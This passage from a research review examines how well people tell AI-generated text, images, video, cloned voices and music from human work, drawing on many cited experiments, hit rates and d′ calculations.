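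People did far better in another test. For *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's own description of the game as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for the human. They said it was premature to claim that language models had passed the test. The stricter procedure may have helped the participants, but GPT-4 is also older than GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the version of LLaMa that passed in San Diego. Jones and Bergen mention earlier three-party tests in which people identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

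In all of these games, the judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine. The avatar experiment by Kober and colleagues is a rare test of what happens when people don't know, and the forewarned women did far better than the others. But even if all 21 women had contributed to both figures, the 95% intervals would run from about 65% to 95% with a warning and from about 32% to 72% without one, so the benefit of a warning could be large or small. A warning doesn't guarantee success either, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators all had one and still tended to pick GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human.

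### What makes a text easier or harder to judge

The instructions given to the model can make a large difference. Adding a persona to the prompt raised the rate at which GPT-4.5 passed for human from 36% to 73%, with the same model and the same game. No other influence on how hard AI text is to detect has such clear evidence. A test with a plain prompt may therefore greatly underestimate how often people would miss AI text from someone trying to deceive them.

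The effect of length is less consistent. Chein and colleagues found longer texts easier to judge, perhaps because each extra sentence gives the reader another chance to notice something. But *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), which tested people on survey answers, found that accuracy was 76% and that the odds of a correct judgment fell by 6.1% with each added word. At that rate, ten more words would reduce accuracy from 76% to about 63%. The longer games in San Diego didn't help interrogators either. More text helps only readers who know what to look for, and it may give readers who rely on misleading signs more of them.

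Readers' accuracy clearly depends on the kind of text, but no one can yet predict how. Readers in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* recognised 112 of 160 chatbot answers and mistook very few specialists' answers for a chatbot's, a d′ of about 2.3. By contrast, Ramos reports a study by Alkhofi in which 20 university language instructors identified machine translations from English into Arabic only 28% of the time. Both kinds of writing are specialised, so familiarity with a field or genre can't be the whole explanation.

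AI text isn't consistently easier for readers to spot in languages other than English. The Hungarian result suggests that it is easier, but the Finnish result and a Japanese survey suggest otherwise. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked 403 people about eight comments on public policy, one by a person and seven by different AI models. The participants had little ability to tell them apart. A program that counted function words and grammatical patterns correctly classified 99.8% of a larger set of 450 comments.

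Participants in the Japanese survey were more likely to think a human wrote the comment from OpenAI's o1 than the one from the less advanced GPT-4o. This resembles the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but the survey used only one comment from each model, so the difference may be due to those particular comments rather than the models.

Newer models may also fool readers without writing more like people. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared 120 essays by four ChatGPT models with 240 by people of different educational levels, half of them writing in a second language. They measured vocabulary in six ways, such as how many different words an essay contained and how soon words recurred. On five of the six measures, every group of human writers differed from every model, and overall the two newest models differed most from the human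 writers. The study didn't test whether readers could tell who had written the essays, but its results suggest that readers who fail to recognise a newer model's writing may be overlooking differences that still exist.

There is little evidence that human editing makes AI text harder to detect, though it would be expected to. Raters in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content* (2025) judged human texts, unedited AI texts, AI texts with light or heavy editing, and AI texts that began as a person's bullet points. They could also call a text a mixture. Their accuracy ranged from 10% for unedited AI text to 30% for heavily edited AI text, a difference that was not statistically significant. They often chose "mixture" for texts that were entirely human or entirely machine-made. When they instead called those texts human or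 AI, they were right only 8 times out of 31, so here too people seem to have mistaken human text for AI text and vice versa.

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, examined how people judge authorship when a simple choice between human and machine no longer fits. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with access to a chatbot, and 12 of them saw a notice that a detection tool would analyse their work. Then 251 judges compared 1,999 pairs of essays, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose which was "written by a human". Nobody told the judges that both writers had access to AI. Most of the essays in both groups closely matched the chatbot's output, so many pairs had no right answer.

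The judges chose the warned writer's essay 54.1% of the time. Tabach calculated that this result would be very unlikely if they were choosing at random, and concluded that they had noticed a real difference that measures of style had missed. That calculation treats the 1,999 answers as independent, although they concern only 41 essays. The result also depends heavily on one warned writer, who never used the chatbot. Without that person's two essays, the figure falls to 52.1% of the roughly 1,800 remaining pairs, which is not significantly different from an even split.

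The judges picked those two essays as human 72% and 76% of the time. Most of these comparisons were between a person's own writing and text that another writer had largely pasted from a chatbot, so they test whether people can recognise human work more directly than the overall figure does. However, both percentages are based on a single writer's prose.

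## Can viewers tell AI images and video from real ones?

Generated images have become harder to recognise. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that adults in the USA identified about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. Das wrote the report for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

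Das gives these figures as shares of the AI images, so they are hit rates, and 54% is close to chance, as the title says, only if people also call about half of real photographs AI. The size of the drop is easier to interpret. If people called the same share of real photographs AI in both cases, d′ fell by about 0.45, whatever that share was.

The decline isn't steady from one experiment to the next. Participants in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) recognised 66.9% of real photographs but only 55.8% of AI images, hardly more than Das reports for the newest models. The choice of pictures can evidently affect accuracy as much as two or three years of technical progress.

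### Everyday pictures

Two other tests found overall accuracy a little above 60%. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 people worldwide who had played Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz. Players saw a random mix of real and generated images and were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. With so many judgments, luck has almost no effect on the average, but people who choose to play a detection game may be better at it than others.

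Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, used only pictures without people. In April 2025 they showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 landscapes, buildings and interiors. Half were photographs from free stock-photo sites, and the rest came from five openly available generators that ranked highly in a public comparison. Participants were right 63.7% of the time. Högemann and colleagues describe this in their abstract as the share of AI images that people identified, but it is the accuracy over all 50 pictures. Participants recognised 68% of the AI images and 59% of the photographs, and the generators differed greatly:

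| Source of the picture | Share that participants called AI |
|---|---|
| Kolors | 87% |
| Playground v2 | 83% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 74% |
| Playground v2.5 | 68% |
| Real photographs | 41% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 29% |

Participants labeled real photographs as AI-generated more often than they did images from FLUX.1-dev. Something in those images or in the photographs therefore misled them, since random guessing would have produced similar rates for both.

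However, each generator supplied only five images, which Högemann and colleagues had picked. Differences between pictures accounted for about 24% of the variation in whether an answer was right, and differences between participants for less than 1%. The researchers calculated that their 5,200 judgments were equivalent to about 197 independent ones, because so many were about the same few pictures. That gives the 63.7% a margin of error of roughly seven points, so people beat chance on this sort of picture. The ranking of generators is less certain. Images from FLUX.1-dev were reliably harder to judge than those from three of the other four generators, but the differences among those other four could be due to the particular images.

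Researchers disagree about which subjects are hardest. Roca and colleagues found portraits easiest, whereas Cooke and colleagues had found faces harder than landscapes. Högemann and colleagues cite an experiment with 50 people that agrees with the Microsoft quiz, with accuracy of about 65% for pictures of men and women, 57% for landscapes and 51% for other objects. They also cite a much larger study, in which 50,444 people made 749,828 judgments about portraits, full-length figures and groups, and recognised 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs. A full-length figure or a group gives a generator more chances to make a visible mistake than a cropped face does, which may partly explain why results for "people" vary so much.

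### Faces

Many of the lowest scores come from experiments with StyleGAN2, the face generator that Frank and colleagues also used. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one program generates faces, a second is trained to distinguish them from photographs, and the first is trained to make faces that the second mistakes for photographs. In experiments by Nightingale and Farid (2022), which Högemann and colleagues summarise, 315 people correctly classified faces as real or generated 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people, who had first seen examples of typical flaws, were right 59% of the time. Nightingale and Farid also found that people considered the generated faces more trustworthy than the real ones.

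Miller and colleagues (2023) found that people judged white AI faces to be human more often than they did photographs of white people. They called this AI hyperrealism. According to *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, their explanation is that generated faces strike people as more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones. Viewers notice these qualities but take them as signs that a face is real, because they expect a fake to look odd.

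The effect probably appeared for white faces because StyleGAN2 learned from photographs in which white people were the largest group. A generator with more examples of one group can reproduce that group's typical features better. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had StyleGAN2 produce faces at random and used software to estimate their race. About 57% of the faces in their experiment looked white, 17% Asian and 6% Black.

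Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed 2,203 students 200 faces each and had them rate each face from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). The students judged 69% of the generated faces and 67% of the photographs to be real, a much smaller gap than Frank and colleagues found among Germans. Overall accuracy was 49%.

The students weren't all guessing, though. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues calculated a score for each student that is 0.5 when the student's ratings don't separate the two kinds of face and approaches 0 or 1 when they separate them well. The scores ran from 0.31 to 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with about 0.04 if everyone had rated the faces at random. Some students could evidently see a difference, but some of them had the labels reversed.

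AI hyperrealism may be less common with newer generators. Many of these use diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps. The 172 participants in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, published in June 2026, judged real faces to be real significantly more often than diffusion-made ones. The reported percentages, 36.8% and 21.3%, look like shares of all trials. If half the trials showed real faces, participants judged about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the generated ones to be real, for an accuracy of about 65%. They also rated the generated faces more distinctive than the real ones (3.18 against 3.05), the reverse of what researchers had found with GAN faces. These results fit Miller and colleagues' explanation, which implies that faces that no longer look unusually average should no longer seem unusually human. But the difference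 in distinctiveness was small, and GAN and diffusion faces differ in other ways too.

Faces from a newer generator can also mislead people. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, published in October 2025, participants saw photographs of real people mixed with new faces made with ChatGPT. They correctly identified 62% of the photographs as real but only 20% of the generated faces as fake, so they called real faces fake nearly twice as often as generated ones. Overall accuracy was 41%, clearly below chance.

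Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that people recognised 80.4% of their ChatGPT-4o portraits as AI-generated. The difference between 20% and 80% is too large to be due to chance. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues had their generators work from existing photographs, while the other team specified new faces. Any differences between the studies' real photographs may also have contributed, because people judge a generated face partly by comparison with the rest of the set. No single detection rate therefore applies to all faces made with ChatGPT.

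ANU Reporter's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* describes how James Dunn and colleagues tested 125 people online, after removing images with obvious visual flaws. The 89 participants with ordinary face-recognition ability did only slightly better than chance (50%). The other 36 were "super-recognisers", people exceptionally good at remembering faces.

The Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026 showed people four headshots, two from the photo library Adobe Stock and two generated by Google's Nano Banana 2.0 from single-sentence descriptions. The Nation (2026) reports that 80% of people aged 18 to 34 could identify the AI images only half the time, which is no better than chance, although four headshots are too few to measure any one person's ability. The result is more worrying because such short prompts take no skill to write.

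In *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 eye-tracking studies and concluded that realistic synthetic media remained difficult to identify even when viewers inspected them closely. People often looked longer because they were uncertain or were checking something, so a long look didn't mean they had found a flaw.

### Altered footage of real people

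Most video experiments before 2025 used deepfakes that start from a real recording. Becker, Conduit and colleagues (2024), in *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, distinguish two main methods. A face swap replaces only the inner part of the face, leaving the original person's ears, hair and head. The result can have mismatched skin tones, blurred edges or a face that shifts slightly as the head moves. "Puppetry" copies another person's movements onto a new figure. It replaces everything visible, including the hair, neck and shoulders, so there is no join between old and new skin.

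How well people spot altered video depends heavily on the quality of the fake. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Korshunov and Marcel in which people recognised 71% of low-quality deepfakes but only 24% of high-quality ones. In other work they summarise, people accepted 60% to 75% of genuine recordings as real and accepted high-quality deepfakes about as often, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

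Becker and colleagues made puppetry deepfakes of actors whose expressions changed from neutral to happy, angry, fearful or sad. They showed 93 people the deepfakes and the original recordings without mentioning manipulation. People rated the emotions in the deepfakes about as intense and as genuine as those in the recordings. The clips lasted 1.2 seconds, and the study did not measure detection because nobody had to identify fakes. But the results suggest that unsuspecting viewers can respond to a well-made deepfake much as they would to a real person.

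The students who judged StyleGAN2's faces did poorly, but the 1,901 students Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested on video did better. Each watched 70 ten-second clips of someone talking to the camera, half of them deepfakes, and rated each clip from "100% fake" to "100% real". About half the students heard the sound. The clips came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a large research collection from 2020, and the fakes were mainly face swaps. The researchers also ran two detection programs on each kind of material. The table shows the results for the students and the better program.

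| Material | Judge | Fakes recognised | Real items recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still faces | Students | 31% | 67% | 49% |
| Still faces | Software | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Video | Students | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| Video | Software | 83% | 14% | 49% |

The software had almost no ability to separate real videos from fake ones. It caught more of the fakes than the students did, but it also classified 86% of the real videos as fake. The students' d′ was about 0.7 on video and roughly zero on faces.

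Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that movement helps people tell real faces from fake ones. A face has to stay consistent as it moves, and people have a lifetime of experience of how faces move. Becker and colleagues cite work that offers some support for this, in which viewers got worse at recognising deepfakes when the faces were upside down, misaligned or partly covered. This suggests that viewers react to the face as a whole and don't rely only on small technical flaws. But Becker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which cutting deepfakes to three seconds did not make them harder to recognise, so if movement helps, viewers need very little of it.

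The experiment can't show that movement was the reason, because the two sets of fakes differed in other ways. The still faces were entirely computer-generated, and the researchers had removed any with visible distortions. The videos contained older face swaps, which they had selected for practical qualities such as good lighting and clear sound. The rating scales also differed, as Pehlivanoglu and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer test would show some people the clips and others single frames from the same clips.

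The software results depend just as much on the material. To keep the video test fair, the researchers excluded programs trained on the same collection of clips. The test therefore shows how existing programs perform on unfamiliar video, but not how well a program designed for such clips could do. An earlier comparison by Groh and colleagues, which the researchers cite, found people and software about equally accurate on video. On still portraits, Kim and colleagues found that recent AI models can tell real faces from generated ones better than people do.

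People also outperformed software in *FakeParts* (2025), an experiment that covered subtler changes than face swapping. Eighty participants each judged 20 clips, about half of them real. Some fakes had a new visual style, some had a region filled in by software, some had invented frames between the real ones, and others were generated from scratch. Participants were right 75.3% of the time, more often than any automatic detector tested. They easily noticed changes of style but had more trouble with filled-in regions and invented frames, so people may do worse than the overall score suggests on footage in which someone has removed a single object.

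### Fully generated video

A system that generates a whole clip doesn't have to fit a new face onto an existing head, so there is no join for viewers to look for. The system still has to keep every object, shadow and movement consistent, which early systems did badly. *FakeParts* found that clips from Google's Veo 2 were already harder to recognise than those from weaker generators because their motion was more coherent.

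In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 participants each judged 18 real clips and 18 generated by Veo 3 (the next version) and two other systems. They were right 60% of the time. Six of the generated clips came from written descriptions, six from animating a still picture, and six from outpainting, which extends a real video beyond the edges of its frame. Accuracy depended on the method and the subject. People did better on historical scenes and film material than on nature, where they often mistook real clips for AI. With only six clips per method, though, a few unusually easy or difficult ones could have produced much of the difference between methods.

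Xue and colleagues tested people on clips from Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Midjourney on everyday health, environmental and entertainment topics. They paired each clip with a real video of a similar scene so that participants couldn't identify the AI clips by subject alone. The lowest-scoring quarter of participants averaged 45% and the highest-scoring quarter 82%, so the overall average must lie between 54% and 73%. The 60% from *Synthetic Realities* falls within that range.

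The most detailed results by generator come from *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026). Twenty reviewers watched real and generated videos of crisis events and labelled each "Real", "Uncertain" or "Generated". Their answers of "Generated" were distributed as follows:

| Source of the video | Share labelled "Generated" |
|---|---|
| Open-source generators | 68.6% |
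| Closed-source generators | 52.9% |
| Kling (closed-source) | 45.1% |
| Seedance 2.0 (closed-source) | 40.7% |
| All generated videos | 60.3% |
| Real videos | 22.8% |

Reviewers missed most of the clips from Seedance 2.0 and Kling. But they labelled Seedance clips "Generated" almost twice as often as real ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent (d′ of about 0.5). Across all generated videos, d′ was about 1.0. There were only 20 reviewers, so the figures are a rough guide to how the general public would do.

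Detection software also missed many of these videos. AI models specially trained to recognise generated video flagged an average of 70.5% of the clips made from text alone, 42.7% when the generator was given a first frame, and 28.3% when it was given both a first and a last frame. This matters for crisis footage because someone faking it can start from a real photograph of the place.

Reviewers also labelled more than a fifth of the real crisis videos "Generated" and were uncertain about another 5.3%. Viewers who dismissed every clip that looked generated would therefore discard a lot of real evidence of disasters and attacks. If they were more suspicious, they would catch more of the Seedance clips but also reject more real videos.

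## Can listeners tell cloned voices and AI music from human recordings?

A generated voice can deceive listeners into thinking that it is human or that it belongs to a particular person. Many experimenters test only the first kind of deception, but engineers have long measured both. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) describes a recurring contest for voice-changing software in which each entry is rated separately on how natural it sounds and whether it seems to come from the intended speaker.

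There are two main kinds of generated voice. To make a generic synthetic voice, the user chooses an age, gender and accent, and the software invents a speaker. To make a voice clone, the user supplies between a few seconds and several minutes of recordings of a real person, and the software reads out any text in that person's voice. Unlike a generic voice, a clone has to sound like a particular person as well as sounding human, and it may resemble that person while still sounding slightly mechanical.

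### Same speaker or different speakers

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested the two kinds of deception separately. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using two short recordings of each person. In January 2024, a magician used the same service to imitate President Biden in automated phone calls that told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary.

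In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices were generated. The table shows how often the typical (median) listener answered "same person".

| Pair of clips | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% |
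| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11% |

A typical listener would therefore believe an impostor who happened to sound like their relative about one time in nine, and an impostor using a clone of the relative's voice about five times in six. Listeners accepted clones less often than genuine recordings, but someone who relied on a voice sounding "wrong" would still miss most of them.

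These listeners were comparing strangers, but limited evidence suggests that people also struggle with voices they know. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people recognised a clone of a familiar professor's voice only 37% of the time. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 people, which found that fake political speeches were harder to recognise with a computer-generated voice than with a voice actor's.

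### Real voice or generated voice

An earlier experiment on whether a voice is real used weaker software. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played 529 people English or Mandarin sentences, each read either by a woman or by a program trained on her recordings. People who heard one clip at a time caught 73% of the generated clips and wrongly called 32% of the real ones fake. Other participants heard both versions of the same sentence and picked out the fake 86% of the time. Signal detection theory predicts only about 78% from the single-clip results, so having a genuine recording for comparison seems to help. But few people who answer a suspicious call have a recording of the real person saying the same words.

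Mai and colleagues also tried to improve performance by first playing half the participants five clips that they were told were fake. This raised their accuracy, weighted by confidence, by about four percentage points. Participants could replay clips freely, but more replays were not associated with better answers. People may have replayed the hardest clips most, so replaying may still help. Without feedback, participants did no better at the end of the 20 questions than at the start.

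In their second experiment, Barrington and colleagues played single clips, averaging about five seconds, to 300 new listeners. Half the clips were clones. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and called 32.6% of the real voices AI-generated.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared cloned voices with generic ones. They took recordings of 40 real speakers, cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech, and used ElevenLabs to generate 40 generic voices with matching genders and accents. Three groups of 50 native English speakers in the UK judged the clips. One group heard real and generic voices, another heard real and cloned voices, and the third heard all three.

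| Experiment | Generated voices | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | Older synthesiser | 73% | 32% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 61% | 33% | 64% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first group | Generic | 59% | 19% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, second group | Clones | 42% | 38% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, third group | Generic | 61% | 28% | 67% | 0.9 |
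| Lavan and colleagues, third group | Clones | 30% | 28% | 51% | 0.1 |

The accuracy figures give real and generated voices equal weight, and the d′ values are calculated from the group percentages. Lavan and colleagues instead averaged individual listeners' d′ scores. Their results are close to the table's except for the third group's score on generic voices. They report 2.93, which is far too high for listeners who missed 39% of the generic voices and called 28% of the real ones AI.

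Listeners could usually tell that a generic voice was AI, but they had almost no ability to tell a clone from a human recording. Clones also made people doubt real speakers. The first two groups heard the same 40 human recordings, but the group that heard them alongside clones called the recordings AI twice as often (38% against 19%).

Barrington's listeners did better on clones than Lavan's, although both teams used ElevenLabs. One likely reason is that Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both real and generated clips, and remade any generated clip with an obvious flaw. Barrington and colleagues edited much less, and some of their speakers were talking freely instead of reading. A careful forger would also clean up a recording, so Lavan's results may better show how well people detect prepared fakes. But the cleaning also removed cues that the real voices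 were human, and a forger can't remove those cues from genuine callers' voices.

Listeners called the clones human about as often as real voices and no more often, so the clones did not show the hyperrealism that Miller and colleagues found in white AI faces. But a voice can seem trustworthy without passing for human. Lavan's first group rated the generic AI voices slightly more trustworthy than the real ones (58 against 54 out of 100) before learning that any of the voices were AI, and later identified most of the generic voices as AI.

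### Better than chance but unreliable

Lavan's experiments are among the three voice studies in Ramos's review in which listeners beat chance, yet Lavan and colleagues wrote that listeners sometimes can't tell AI voices from human ones. By Ramos's method, accuracy with 50 listeners has to reach about 64% to count as above chance. Listeners reached that only for the generic AI voices, so the above-chance result can't be about clones.

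Of the three studies, Yoon, Oh and Kent (2026) found the highest accuracy. According to Ramos, its 36 native Korean listeners were right in 75.4% of trials, with an interval of about 59% to 87%. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) found the lowest, 59% among 54 Spanish and Japanese listeners, who did better in their own language.

Barrington's and Mai's listeners beat chance, but about a third of their answers were wrong, so both teams consider people unreliable. Mai and colleagues found that averaging many people's answers about each clip removed most of the errors. Given a random fake clip and a random real one, an individual's ratings ranked them correctly about 74% of the time, while the crowd's average did so about 95% of the time. Averaging couldn't have helped if everyone had been guessing. However, a person answering the phone usually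 has to judge alone, so they can't rely on averaging.

Newer software has made cloned voices harder to detect, although the hit rate has barely changed. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about speech from 138 systems and from real speakers. They caught 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in a similar experiment from 2021. Over the same period, the share of real speech they mistook for fake rose from 27% to 36%, so d′, a measure of how well listeners distinguish the two, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. People seem to have kept catching fakes at about the old rate only by becoming more suspicious of all voices. Commercial systems and those built like language models were the hardest to recognise, with hit rates of 61% to 66%.

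### When the caller is an impostor

Mai and colleagues describe a Hong Kong bank manager who took a call in 2020 from someone he believed was a company director he had spoken to before. The caller asked for $35 million, and the manager sent $400,000 before he realised something was wrong. This kind of error, called a miss, can cost a great deal of money. A false alarm does little harm if the listener hangs up and rings the person's usual number, but it can be serious if the listener refuses to help a relative who is really in trouble.

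Suppose 1,000 people get an urgent call for money in a relative's voice, and 50 of the calls use cloned voices. If they judged voices as well as Barrington's listeners, they would catch about 30 of the clones and miss 20. They would also suspect about 310 of the 950 genuine callers, so only about one suspicion in eleven would be correct. If they were suspicious enough to catch 90% of the clones, at the same d′ they would also suspect about 70% of the genuine callers. Checking the caller's identity another way avoids this trade-off because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounds.

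Real calls also differ from the experiments in ways that probably make detection harder. A phone line narrows the range of sound and adds noise, which could hide flaws in a clone and make a real voice sound artificial. *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) gives some indication of this risk. The researchers lowered the quality of their professionally recorded real clips, and some of the 102 participants said they judged by noise, echo or a tinny sound because they could hear no difference in how the voices spoke. Participants caught 37% of the fakes on average, though a hit rate alone doesn't show how well they could tell fake from real.

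Stress and surprise may matter more. As *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out, most experiments use short, neutral sentences without context. Unlike Barrington's forewarned listeners, a fraud victim usually isn't thinking about fakes, and the caller may be pressing for an immediate decision. Distraction would probably lower sensitivity, while not expecting a fake would bias the listener towards "human", and both would reduce the hit rate.

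The person who answers has the advantage of being able to keep the caller talking. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer clips more accurately, and they suggest asking open-ended questions. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mai and colleagues found that clip length made almost no difference, although none of their clips lasted more than 11 seconds. The advice is sensible, but these experiments used recordings, so they don't show how well it works in a live conversation.

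### Music

The best-known figure about AI music comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in October 2025 for the music-streaming service Deezer. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of 9,000 adults in eight countries "couldn't tell the difference" between AI music and human music. Deezer markets itself partly on its software for labelling AI tracks, so it has an interest in the result.

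Each participant heard three tracks and said which, if any, were entirely AI-generated. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock. Two were AI-generated, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Participants failed unless they got all three right, O'Brien explains in The Verge's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*.

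The 97% is therefore the share of people who made at least one mistake. Average accuracy could be anywhere from 3%, if everyone who failed got every track wrong, to 68%, if they all got two of the three right. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so the 3% pass rate suggests that people weren't just guessing but were misled by something about these particular tracks. O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people. They were right in 43% of their judgments, and one of them got all three right. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on the scoring rule.

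In August 2026, BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* still repeated the figure that only 3% of listeners could tell the difference. It added that Deezer was receiving 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all uploads. AI tracks make up a much smaller share of what people hear. In November 2025, they were 34% of uploads but only about 0.5% of streams.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more careful experiment with a less dramatic result. The researchers paired songs that users of Suno, a commercial music generator, had shared on Reddit with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. Each of the 308 listeners judged four pairs. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, but listeners could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI, or that they couldn't tell.

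Listeners picked a single song in 57% of their answers, and 60% of those picks were correct. Counting every answer, including "both", "neither" and "can't tell", they were right 34% of the time.

Listeners who picked one song were right 53% of the time when the researchers paired songs at random and 66% when they matched songs that sounded alike. For matched songs with lyrics, accuracy was 75%. Differences in style may distract people, so matching the songs may make it easier to notice what is odd about the AI version. Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that similarity causes the improvement. However, they used only ten matched pairs and ten songs for the random pairs, and when they allowed for some pairs being harder than others, the effect was no longer significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.10).

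A test that uses only a few tracks can produce a very misleading score. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), people who heard music without labels correctly identified its source 56.9% of the time for upbeat music but only 13.7% of the time for calm music. About 80% thought the calm human piece was AI, and 76% thought the calm AI piece was human. They could evidently hear a difference but misjudged which piece was which, like many of the poetry readers in Porter and Machery's experiment. Of those who preferred the calm AI piece, 94% believed that a person had written it.

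Even musically trained listeners can struggle when they have only a melody to judge. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026), 71 musically trained people heard 18 melodies and decided whether each was by a composer, by AI or by both together. They correctly identified 45% of the composer's own melodies, compared with the 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three answers, and their answers for the AI and mixed melodies were close to random. The generator had learned from 16 of the composer's vocal works, so it was imitating one person's style. The melodies also lacked singing and studio production, which would have given Figueiredo's listeners more clues.

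## What do good judges notice, and can it be taught?

Many people who can't tell machine work from human work notice real features of a text or a face but misread what those features mean. A few people read them correctly, so perhaps others could learn to.

### Cues that mislead readers

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. Some came from real websites, and the rest came from language models that the researchers had customised. In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Neither paying people for correct answers nor telling them after each answer whether they were right helped much, although the Czech readers tested by Milička and colleagues did learn from feedback.

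The readers agreed with one another slightly more often than by chance, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas. To identify them, Jakesch and colleagues measured many features of the texts and checked whether each one made readers more likely to answer "AI" and whether it was really more common in AI text.

| Feature of the text | Readers took it as a sign of | It was more common in |
|---|---|---|
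| Nonsensical content | AI | AI text |
| Repetition | AI | AI text |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | Human text |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | Human text |
| First-person words such as "I" | A person | Neither |
| Family topics | A person | Neither |

Readers also associated contractions such as "I'm" with human writers. When they explained their judgments, 40% of the explanations concerned content, and many readers thought only a person would write about family or life experiences. But thousands of people write about these subjects in dating profiles, so a language model trained on those profiles can write about them too.

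The texts contained usable clues. Jakesch and colleagues had another 1,300 people say whether each text was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who had written it. They found 12.7% of the AI texts repetitive, compared with 7.1% of the human ones. A rule that called a text AI if any rater found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, while readers who judged authorship directly were right 51.7% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that readers could have reached 58.8% by relying on these two signs alone. This slightly overstates what one reader could do, because the rule combined two or three people's opinions of each text.

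Text generators can be tuned to exploit readers' mistaken ideas about how people write. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict whether a reader would take a text for human, then used it to produce AI texts with the features that readers associate with human writing. Although the software predicted only 58% of individual judgments correctly, new readers judged 65.7% of the tuned texts to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written. At those rates, readers given an equal mix of the two would be right 43% of the time. The tuning didn't require a more capable language model, so how human a text seems may depend more on its readers' assumptions than on the system that wrote it.

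### Readers who are nearly always right

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found readers who did far better. They hired freelancers to judge 300 non-fiction articles in English, in five batches of 60. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. For each, a language model wrote another from the same title and subtitle. The readers saw the articles in random order without their titles, spent five to eight minutes on each, and explained every judgment in a paragraph.

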